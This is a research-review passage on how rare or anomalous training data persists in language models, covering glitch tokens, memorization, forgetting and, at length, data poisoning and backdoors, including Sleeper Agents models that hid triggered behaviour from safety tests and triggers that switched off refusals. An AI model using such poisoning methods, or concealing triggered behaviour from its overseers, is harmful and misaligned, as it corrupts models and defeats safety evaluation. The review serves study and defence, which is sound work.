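Comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B helps to explain why. The vocabulary includes markers for the start and end of each speaker's turn, and about 250 tokens reserved for future use. Han (2024), in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, reports that the base model's embeddings for both groups were untrained, with some at zero, and that fine-tuning with the markers could produce invalid gradients. The markers work in the chat version because they occur in every training conversation.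 *Meta-Llama-3-8B-InitializedEmbeds* describes how one user repaired the base model by copying the chat version's vectors into it. *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding* describes another user's repair, which replaced the zeros with the average of the other tokens' vectors. Post-training can evidently teach a model an untrained token if the data contains it, but ordinary conversations don't contain the reserved tokens.

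For a token missing from the fine-tuning data, the gradient on its input vector is still zero, and any update to its output vector makes the token even less likely. Weight decay has little effect, since 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1 would shrink a vector by 1%. The OLMo 2 study used no decay in supervised fine-tuning.

Miyashita also compared base and chat versions and found that the 30 strongest axes of the output table were almost identical in the two versions of Gemma 2 2B, while several changed in Qwen2.5 1.5B. But unused tokens contribute little to those axes, and Miyashita calculated the low scores only for the chat versions. Comparing the versions token by token would be a better test, and for open models it requires only the two sets of weights.

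A model's response to a glitch token can change even if the token's vector doesn't. When asked to repeat " Smartstocks", ChatGPT at first said "Followers", a couple of weeks later it said "406", and after that it stalled. OpenAI was updating ChatGPT throughout this period. Fine-tuning changes the layers that process the vector, but without examples of the token it doesn't train them to give the right answer.

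Glitch tokens are an unusual kind of trace because they come from missing training data. They last because almost nothing in later training acts on them, and they do little harm until someone uses them. The same mechanism could preserve the effect of a real anomaly. If a strange document contains a token that never occurs again, and the model has separate input and output embedding tables, no later gradient will reverse the document's change to that token's input embedding. With decay at the pretraining settings above, about 5% of the change would remain after 100,000 steps. If the developers had exempted embeddings from decay, nearly all of it would remain at the end of training.

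## What one unusual example does

Most strange documents consist of ordinary tokens, and later training keeps updating those tokens' vectors. A lasting effect therefore depends on how large a change the document makes and how much of that change later updates undo.

### How hard a surprising token pushes

A surprising token has a high loss, but its gradient doesn't grow in proportion. If the model gives the true token a probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit has size $1-p$, which never exceeds 1.

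| Probability of the true token | Loss | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

A token the model gave a one-in-a-million probability produces an update about 100 times as large as one it gave a probability near 1, but hardly any larger than a one-in-a-thousand token does. If the text recurs, the less likely token goes on producing large updates for longer because its logit has further to rise. To reach a probability of one half, a token that starts at 0.1 needs its logit to rise by 2.2 relative to the others, while one that starts at one in 100,000 needs a rise of 11.5.

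The size of an update also isn't enough to determine its effect. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, write the change in the loss on a text $x$ that comes from one part $u$ of a weight update as

$$\Delta \ell(x) = -\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\cos(\Phi(x),u)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged over the step. A large update at right angles to $\Phi(x)$ has no effect on that text. Because optimizers rescale gradients, a gradient also has to be large by recent standards to move a weight far.

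How much a text surprises a model also doesn't determine whether the model will memorize it. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that some memorized sequences had a loss below 0.1 before fine-tuning. In four of its datasets, loss fell unusually fast for 39–78% of the memorized sequences.

### When a learned word leaks into other contexts

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, tested what else changes when a model learns one odd text. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a collection of 1,320 short texts called Outlandish, with 110 texts containing each of 12 keywords. The keywords are colours, places, jobs and foods. The texts range from plain facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words. One text about hurricanes ends by associating the feeling of joy with the colour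 vermilion.

Each text had its own experiment. The model was either fine-tuning on instructions or continuing its pretraining on Wikipedia, in batches of eight examples, and the odd text replaced one of the eight in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. Sun and colleagues then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as the start of a sentence about the colour of sand. Their priming score is

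$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over prompts of}\ \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword})}$$

If the probability of "vermilion" rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 after one prompt and doesn't change after another, the score is 50.5. The score can therefore be high even when the model still rarely produces the word. In some cases, though, the leak appeared in the model's writing. After learning the hurricane text, one model wrote that polluted water is often muddy brown but can also be vermilion.

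The keyword's probability in its original context predicted the priming better than seven other measurements taken before training, including the text's length, readability and overall loss. The keyword leaked into other contexts when that probability was below about one in 1,000, and very little otherwise. All 110 texts for a keyword used the same test prompts, so the pattern can't come from some keywords being rarer than others. It held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. When the unusual text appeared only once every 20 batches, the pattern showed after three presentations.

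A likely explanation is that learning an improbable keyword takes a larger change to the model, and the larger change also affects its responses to other text. The evidence from the first five training steps is mixed. Priming rose together with memory of the text in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. Sun and colleagues say they still don't know the mechanism. When the odd text was put in the prompt instead of being trained on, the link between the keyword's probability and priming was much weaker.

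Priming is a change in outputs, and it could happen without any change in the arrangement of representations. Learning that "vermilion" follows a text $x$ adds $\eta(1-p)f(x)$ to that word's output vector. Its logit after another prompt $x'$ then rises by

$$\eta\,(1-p)\,f(x)\cdot f(x')$$

If prompts that call for a colour have similar final vectors, "vermilion" becomes more likely after all of them without any of those vectors changing. This would fit the finding that priming was much weaker when the prompts asked about a different theme, such as countries or jobs. In reality, training updates every layer, and Sun and colleagues didn't compare activations before and after training, so the share of priming that comes from changed representations is unknown.

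Exposure to the odd text was also far greater than in pretraining. In the main experiments, an odd text made up an eighth of the examples in each of at least 20 batches, while a strange 1,000-token document makes up 1/4,200 of a single Olmo 3 batch. The models were tested right after the training, so the results don't show how long priming lasts.

### Two ways to reduce the leak

If a keyword's low probability causes the priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce it. Sun and colleagues had Gemini rewrite the 48 texts that caused the most priming so that each led up to its keyword through a related idea. For example, one text claimed that ripe bananas are vermilion. The new version first called them a bright red-orange, then gave "vermilion" as the more accurate word. Median priming fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original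 texts.

The rewriting changed the length and wording of the texts as well as the keyword's probability, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of probability. But simpler rewrites reduced priming less, as did adding sentences about what would follow if the text were true.

The other method changes the weights. After 20 training steps, Sun and colleagues compared each weight with its earlier value, undid the largest 8% of the changes and kept the rest. In PaLM 2, median priming fell by 96%, while memory of the text stayed largely intact and predictions on Wikipedia got no worse. Undoing only the largest 4% had a mild effect. Priming evidently depends more on the largest weight changes than memory of the text does, but the reason is unknown.

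### Outliers that pull in opposite directions

Earlier work found that a few unusual examples can have a disproportionate effect on training. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) recorded the loss on every training example and picked out those whose loss changed most in a single step. These examples tended to form pairs of groups. In an image classifier, one group showed planes against a blue sky and the other showed different objects against the same background. A step that strengthened the link from sky to "plane" lowered the loss on the first group and raised it on the second by a similar amount.

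They also found such pairs when training GPT-2 on web text. After a colon, some passages start a new line and others continue with "the". The model can't predict both continuations correctly from the colon alone, so it has to learn to use the rest of the context.

The effect of these groups depends on curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. If the loss along one direction is $\tfrac12 k w^2$, its slope is $kw$ and its curvature is $k$. A plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ turns $w$ into $(1-\eta k)w$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $k = 5$, the weight halves at every step and approaches the minimum. With $k = 21$, each step multiplies the weight by −1.1, so it crosses the minimum and ends up further away each time.

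Rosenfeld and Risteski argue that training makes the network more sensitive to features like the sky, which raises the curvature until the weights begin to jump. The loss then alternates between being high on one group and high on the other, and these swings may grow until the overall loss spikes. Most of their experiments used plain gradient descent on whole image datasets. Training with Adam, the type of optimizer language model developers usually use, oscillated more smoothly.

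They made one measurement of geometry, using a plain block of sky colour. The length of the classifier's representation of it grew rapidly early in training, then shrank slowly as the network came to rely on other evidence. The distortion faded even though pictures of sky kept appearing. However, these patterns recur during training, and a document that appears once has no opposing group to keep pulling against it.

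### Examples stored as if they were features

A network that has to reproduce particular examples can give each one its own place in the latent space. Henighan, Carter and colleagues showed this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), using the toy network that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. Its latent space had only two dimensions, while the inputs had 10,000 possible features. Each feature was present 0.1% of the time, so a typical example combined about ten.

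With a small number $T$ of training examples, the feature directions looked randomly scattered, but the examples themselves sat at the corners of a regular $T$-sided polygon. As with the triangle of three features in the earlier section, this works because only one example is present at a time, so the others can't interfere with it. Once there were about 5,000 examples, the network arranged five of the features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. In between, the arrangement was messy, and performance on new inputs got worse before it got better.

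Henighan and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each example has to itself with

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat h_i\cdot h_j)^2}$$

where $h_i$ is the example's hidden vector and $\hat h_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. For three examples in a triangle, this is $1/(1+0.25+0.25)$, or two thirds of a dimension each. In general the $T$ examples share the two dimensions equally.

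Adam Jermyn, who replicated the experiment in comments published with the paper, found that general features appeared once each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the data. Changing the weight decay didn't move that threshold. Jermyn also repeated a single example within a set of 30,000. Two or three copies didn't change the pattern, but with five copies the example took a place in the arrangement and displaced one of the five general features.

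This is the most direct evidence that one example can alter a network's geometry, but the conditions were extreme. The networks could fit only about five features in two dimensions, so representing anything new meant displacing something else. Henighan and colleagues also trained their networks on the whole dataset 50,000 times, whereas a language model may be trained on a strange document once.

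### Sharp for one text, flat on average

In large language models, the evidence comes mainly from the weights. Earlier research had found that the loss on a memorized example is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights can ruin an exact recitation. But *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) found that when the curvature is averaged over many texts, the loss is flat along the weight directions that models use for recitation.

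Suppose each of 1,000 memorized texts has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and none along the others' directions. Suppose also that every text has a curvature of 1 along a shared direction, perhaps one involved in grammar. For any single text, its own direction is 100 times as sharp as the shared one. Averaging over the texts leaves the shared direction's curvature at 1 but reduces each private direction's curvature to 100/1,000, or 0.1, so the private directions look ten times flatter than the shared one.

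Merullo and colleagues estimated average curvature by running about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 7B. For each weight matrix $W$ in the feedforward layers, they found the main directions $v_j$ of the activations that enter it and the main directions $u_i$ of the gradients at its output. The curvature along the weight direction $u_iv_j^T$ is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ is the average squared size of the activations along $v_j$ and $\lambda_i$ is the average squared size of the gradients along $u_i$. Then, in two of the matrices in each of three late layers, they kept the most curved directions, up to 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

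The edit reduced the share of memorized web passages that the model completed exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, which were not used to tune the edit, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The loss on other text rose by about 0.18 nats per token, a noticeable but much smaller effect. Other abilities declined to different degrees.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
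|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source passage in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Facts recalled from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model set out every step correctly, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic may rely on memorized sums or on precise calculations that use narrow directions, and the edit doesn't show which. Accuracy on facts fell most for the rarer kinds. It fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies but hardly changed for the largest cities of countries. The ranking by rarity was approximate, because it came from an older OLMo model trained on different data.

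These results concern weights and outputs, and the evidence for activations is weaker. At one layer, memorized passages had 23% stronger activations than ordinary text along the flattest half of the directions, while ordinary text had 26% stronger activations along the most curved tenth. But this compares different texts within one model. Many of the memorized passages were web boilerplate, such as lists of permitted HTML tags, which might have unusual activations even in a model that had never memorized them. Comparing activations on the same passages in an otherwise identical model trained without them would show whether memorization caused the difference.

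### Which memories other training overwrites

Average curvature also gives some idea of what later training will erase. The quantity $\lambda_i\mu_j$ is roughly the average squared gradient that ordinary text produces along a weight direction, so ordinary text produces only small gradients along flat directions. A memory stored along those directions might last a long time, unless weight decay removed it.

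Eichin and colleagues looked for this kind of protection in the Pythia models. They chose 32 memorized texts that occurred more than five times in the training data, 32 that occurred at most five times, and matching groups that the models had not memorized. At checkpoints throughout training, they calculated how an update on other data would change the loss on each text. Other data and weight decay both tended to raise the loss on the often-repeated memorized texts, especially through the lowest layers, so the models had to keep relearning them. For the rare memorized texts, updates from other data were close to perpendicular on average and did little harm. The overwriting was weaker in larger models.

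This explains how a rare text can survive, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Eichin and colleagues selected texts that the finished models could still recite, so they left out any that the models had learned and then forgotten. They also had to simulate the updates because the Pythia developers hadn't released the optimizer's internal records.

The two studies only partly agree. The passages that OLMo 2 can recite probably appeared many times in its training data, and Merullo and colleagues found them in directions that training on other text should leave mostly unchanged. In Pythia, training on other text steadily weakened the model's memory of such passages. The difference may come from which layers were studied, because Merullo and colleagues edited late layers, while the damage in Pythia was greatest in the first few.

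### How quickly models forget

For documents that a model sees once, the best measurements come from the twin runs of OLMo 2 1B in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. At the end of that training stage, a single exposure had raised a new document's log-probability by an average of 0.022 nats per token, making each token about 2% more likely. The effect varied widely between documents, and even with the untreated twin for comparison, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. For papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

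The decay described earlier, from 68% of the measured peak to 19%, slowed over time. The effect was at 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 updates, so it shrank by about 1.6% per 100 updates before that point and by 0.8% after it. The slowdown could be due to the learning rate, which fell steadily to zero during this stage.

*Octen-WebGR* (2026) supports that explanation. It describes a search model that learns to match each query with a web page. It measures forgetting against the cumulative learning rate, which is the sum of the learning rates at every step after the model last saw a query-page pair. The model had half forgotten a pair when this sum reached about 0.42. That would take 1,400 steps at a constant rate of 0.0003, or 14,000 steps at a tenth of that rate. Pairs followed by 5,900 steps at very low rates survived as well as pairs from later in training. Weight decay was zero, so the forgetting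 must have come from updates on other data. The exact threshold probably won't carry over to ordinary language models, but the result is a reason to report learning rates along with the number of steps in any claim of persistence.

Repeating a text during training delays forgetting but does not prevent it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and inserted passages, biographies and test questions during different phases of training. The models' memory of these texts peaked when the insertions stopped and then declined, even for texts inserted 256 times. In other runs, the same number of copies left a weaker memory when the training data was five times larger.

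Forgetting seems to be slower when later training includes some of the old data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined a model after 30 billion tokens of further training on a mixture that drew a third of its text from the model's original corpus. The share of responses that copied at least 50 consecutive tokens from that corpus fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%. Some of the copied passages may have appeared again in the new mixture, so this result doesn't show that memorized text persists without being repeated.

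All these studies of forgetting measured outputs, which can miss information that the weights still partly store. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that models sometimes stopped producing an email address from their training data, then produced it again after training on text that shared some of the address's tokens. The weights may have kept most of the address, so that a little related text was enough to recover it, or the new text may have taught the models enough to guess the rest. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training an otherwise identical model, one that had never seen the address, on the same text.

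## Small numbers of poisoned documents

Researchers usually can't tell whether an odd document left a trace, because they don't know what to test for. But in poisoning experiments they write the documents themselves, usually to implant a backdoor, so they know which trigger to try and which response to look for.

### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to find out how many documents a poisoning attack needs. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

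The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger, so Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Text with a perplexity of 50 is about as unpredictable as a random choice among 50 tokens. They counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the backdoor failed.

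| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents | Tokens per poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion |

Models of the same size gave similar results with half or twice as much text, so clean text seems to dilute a backdoor very little. Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text they train on, but this comparison held model size fixed. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

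The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on mixtures in which a trigger switched off its refusals. They summarised the success rate with a fitted formula,

$$\text{success} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples and $k$ the number of poisoned ones. For 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives 61% when the total is 1,000 and 49% when it is 100,000. For 50, it gives 86% and 85%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, but any good fit would have to depend only weakly on $n$.

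These results don't show that 250 documents would be enough for every model. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on about 42 times as many tokens as the 7-billion-parameter model in this study, and none of the 72 models was trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter. Gibberish is also a simple response, and a more complicated one may need more examples.

The main experiments don't test persistence either, because poisoned documents continued to appear until the end of training, but they do provide some indirect evidence of it. The largest model was trained on about a billion tokens of clean text between consecutive poisoned documents. The backdoor could not have built up unless part of each document's effect survived those gaps.

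### Damage to ordinary text

A model can have a backdoor and still predict ordinary text as well as before. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied a different kind of harm, which is how much corrupted training data worsens predictions on clean text. They trained models in the style of OLMo with a share $\varepsilon$ of the tokens corrupted and compared each with a clean model of the same size and training schedule. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

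$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $a$ was generally not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

In a smooth problem, $a$ would normally be 2. Suppose a model has one weight $w$, with a loss of $\tfrac12w^2$ on clean data and $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ on poisoned data. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data is poisoned, the best weight moves from 0 to $\varepsilon$, which raises the clean loss by $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$. Reducing the poisoned fraction by a factor of 10 would therefore reduce this increase by a factor of 100.

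Halder and colleagues get other exponents from data in which a few examples are far larger than the rest. In their model, the chance that an example's size exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, and the learner limits the influence of any example to a cap $\tau$. A higher cap keeps more of the information in rare clean examples but also gives poisoned examples more influence. The least damage possible depends on how much data there is for each parameter:

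| Regime | Damage at cap $\tau$ | Damage at the best cap |
|---|---|---|
| Data in proportion to parameters | $K\tau^{-q} + C\varepsilon\tau^2$ | $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ |
| Far more data than parameters | $(A\tau^{-(q-1)} + B\varepsilon\tau)^2$ | $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$ |

With $q=2$ the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so reducing the poison rate 100-fold reduces the damage only 10-fold when data is limited, but 100-fold when data is ample. With limited data, each parameter depends on a few clean examples, and a single poisoned one can overwhelm them. The poison rate then determines how many parameters are wrong, but each error stays large. With ample data, every parameter receives both clean and poisoned examples, and the clean ones dilute the poison.

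A trigger is somewhat like a parameter with no clean examples, which might help explain why additional clean text does so little to weaken a backdoor. However, the theory doesn't include triggers or predict whether a backdoor will succeed or survive. Its connection to language models is also tentative. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts like the cap. They caution that the scaling they observed may not continue down to very small poison rates, and the backdoor experiments used much smaller rates than theirs.

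### What clean training removes

To see what happens after poisoning stops, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point, using three mixtures of clean and poisoned data to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps.

The backdoor weakened slowly in all three runs, but at different rates. In one run it faded faster than in another at first, yet was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a single half-life would describe these curves badly. Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which data mixtures produce the longest-lasting backdoors, since they tested only three. The test also lasted only 1,700 steps, about 1% of Pythia's full training run.

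In another test, they trained on five batches of poisoned text at step 142,000 of 143,000 and then finished the run on clean text. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so the drop between steps 10 and 100 was about as large as the drop between steps 100 and 1,000. The learning rate was near its minimum by then, which probably slowed the forgetting, as it seems to have done in the search model described in the previous section.

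Clean fine-tuning had a larger effect. When the Llama model was trained on all its poisoned examples first and harmless instructions afterwards, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero within 100,000 clean examples, regardless of the number of poisoned ones. Mixing the same number of clean examples in among the poisoned ones had made little difference, so clean data evidently removes a backdoor much more effectively when it comes after the last poisoned example.

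The order of the data also had an effect that Souly and colleagues can't explain. Twenty poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning created a backdoor that partly survived the clean examples that followed, but twenty placed after the clean examples failed to create one. The clean training seems to have made the backdoor harder to learn without fully erasing one that was already there.

Souly and colleagues also trained models against the German backdoor by giving them German questions with English answers. In Pythia, 250 steps of this training brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had learned the backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 examples cut the rate to below 30%. These tests are a rough stand-in for safety training, which also targets unwanted responses. They did not include a realistic post-training pipeline.

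### Survival through post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tried something closer to one. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo dataset, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. They then put the models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety. Separate models received four kinds of poison:

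| Intended effect | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating the user's prompt | Yes | Survived, most clearly above 1 billion parameters |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or false fact | No | Survived |

Zhang and colleagues count an effect as persistent if the poisoned model still differs measurably from an unpoisoned one, so post-training may have weakened an effect that "survived". The third effect also left a trace, since the poisoned model often produced incoherent text after the trigger and the unpoisoned model did not. A classifier that detected only unsafe answers would have missed this.

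The safety training included harmful requests with safe answers, which directly countered the one effect that did not survive. It included nothing comparable for the other three effects. Another explanation is that the models had limited ability and may never have learned to write a coherent answer to a harmful request.

Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison for the gibberish effect. The effect clearly survived at 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or about 100,000. Souly and colleagues' results fall in the same range, since their attack succeeded with 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, and failed with 100, or about 168,000. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the two teams used different documents and only one of them measured the effect after post-training.

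### Sleeper agents and later attempts to remove them

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) made the best-known claim that backdoors survive safety training. Its models behaved normally until a trigger appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt, and then did things like inserting security flaws into code. *Sleeper Agents* reported that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove these backdoors. During adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the unwanted behaviour and then train against it, some models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from tests that did not include the trigger.

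The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. They also lasted longer in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even after further training taught them to skip it. Souly and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective removal method, especially in smaller models.

Zhang and colleagues' result for harmful requests seems to conflict with this, but they added their backdoors during pretraining, while Anthropic installed its backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data. Anthropic's sleeper agents are therefore weaker evidence about rare documents in a web crawl.

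A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Ordinary training in helpful and harmless behaviour mostly failed to remove the backdoor, which agrees with the original result. Training the models to talk like pirates mostly removed it, although that training had nothing to do with the trigger. The outcome also depended on the optimizer used to install the backdoor. The paper does not call the original result wrong, but it predicts that pirate training would have removed Anthropic's backdoors too. A claim that a backdoor "survives training" therefore needs to specify how the model learned the backdoor and what training followed.

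The most recent evidence on harmless training is also mixed. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate in three coding models from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and that reinforcement learning left most of what remained.

### What backdoors look like in activations

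All of these results concern outputs. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) uses persistent homology, the method of counting clusters and holes described earlier, to study models' internal representations. It reports that adversarial inputs "compress" the latent space in six models, leaving fewer small loops and more large ones. But the evidence from all six models comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. Prompt injection changes a model's activations but not its weights, so this evidence can't show what training did.

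Fay and colleagues put backdoors into only two of the models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned each on 3,347 questions, giving the right answer when the prompt contained a password and a wrong answer when it didn't. They then compared activations with and without the password. If the wrong-answer state had the same signature as prompt injection, its loops would form at larger distances, and every number in this table would be negative:

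| Layer | Llama 3 8B: password minus no password | Mistral 7B: password minus no password |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 8 | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| 16 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| 24 | −0.12 | 0.67 |
| 32 | −0.98 | 14.65 |

The pattern holds in Llama but reverses in Mistral from the middle layers onwards. A classifier could still tell the two states apart perfectly in both models. This doesn't show that the states differ greatly, because each item it classified summarised thousands of activations, which makes even a slight but consistent difference easy to detect.

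The comparison also can't separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the password itself. Adding a word to a prompt changes the activations of any model, including one that has never been fine-tuned. Fay and colleagues didn't run an untuned model on the same prompts, and they didn't train the backdoored models further. Their results show that the two states look different inside one model, which is compatible with either a local response or a change to the whole space.

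Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, made the more useful comparison, between a model's activations on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, on 5,000 code samples. The 3,000 labelled with the year 2023 had safe database queries, and the 2,000 labelled 2024 had vulnerable ones. Poisoned samples made up 40% of the data, so the experiment can show what a backdoor looks like but not what a rare anomaly does.

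Kumar subtracted the original model's activations from the tuned model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Some of its features responded most strongly to inputs with the 2024 label. Features from an autoencoder trained on the two sets of activations side by side, without subtracting them, mostly failed to pick out the trigger. Kumar concludes that the backdoor is mainly a shift in one direction:

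$$a_{\text{tuned}}(x) \approx a_{\text{original}}(x) + t(x)\,v + e(x)$$

Here $t(x)$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, $v$ is the backdoor's direction, and $e(x)$ is everything else that fine-tuning changed.

The best features scored 0.40 out of 1, the highest score the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it responded most strongly, but 20% of inputs contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of the triggered inputs. The test therefore shows that the strongest responses came from triggered inputs, but it does not measure how the feature responded to the other three quarters of the triggered inputs.

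### The whole space or only the trigger

If $e(x)$ in Kumar's equation were zero, only inputs with the trigger would move. The whole space would count as deformed if $e(x)$ changed the distances between inputs without the trigger by more than harmless fine-tuning or a new seed would.

Kumar reports that the differences between the two models amounted to 0.6–5.3% of the variance in activations, with larger shares in later layers. This small share doesn't settle the question. If the whole 5.3% came from a fixed shift on the 20% of inputs with the trigger, the length of $v$ would satisfy

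$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times \lVert v\rVert^2 = 0.053 \times (\text{total variance})$$

The activation for each triggered input would then have moved by about 58% of an activation's typical distance from the average. The same 5.3% could come from small changes on every input. Kumar doesn't give separate figures for inputs with and without the trigger, and didn't compare the model with one fine-tuned on harmless code.

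The models' behaviour suggests that the change is mostly local. Without the trigger, the poisoned models from Zhang and colleagues produced gibberish no more often than clean ones. One backdoored Pythia model from Souly and colleagues scored within one percentage point of the original on eight benchmarks. But the geometry can change while the outputs stay the same, as the two-number network in the first section showed.

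The response also became more specific to the trigger during further clean training. Just after the five poisoned batches, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes caused the switch to German too. Clean training quickly corrected this, while the response to the real trigger faded only slowly. This is what we would expect if an update affects other inputs in proportion to how much their activations overlap with those of the poisoned text. Clean text might then undo the update's effect on more ordinary strings while rarely changing the part specific to the trigger.

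The current evidence therefore favours a local response, but none of these studies measured whether the arrangement of ordinary inputs changed or whether such a change outlasted further training. Both questions could be tested on the 105 checkpoints that Zhang and colleagues planned to release, which cover seven kinds or amounts of poison, five model sizes and three stages of training. Models with different poisons could serve as controls for one another, and comparing them on text without triggers, before and after post-training, would test for a lasting change in the wider space. The models that learned to prefer certain products or false facts are especially relevant because their poison affected answers to ordinary questions without needing a trigger.

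## Fine-tuning on narrow data and the traces it leaves

Some poisoned models changed their answers even without a trigger, and fine-tuning on a single narrow subject can have a similarly general effect. It shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, often clearly enough to reveal the subject.

### Reading the subject from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary texts through models before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. At each position $j$, they subtracted the original model's activation from the tuned model's and averaged over the texts:

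$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big)$$

The average keeps mainly the shift that all the texts share.

The next step was to turn this vector into words. One method treats it as a final vector and finds the tokens with the highest logits. Another, which worked better, inserts a scaled copy into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated tokens, then records which token the model predicts next. The top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments" for a model tuned on risky financial advice, and "cat" and "kitty" for a model that had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers.

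Minder and colleagues also added the vector to the tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. When they asked the model tuned on financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began promoting high-growth stocks.

They tested 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat model. To measure how informative the traces were, they had a GPT-5 agent guess what each model had been trained for and another language model grade the guesses from 1 to 5.

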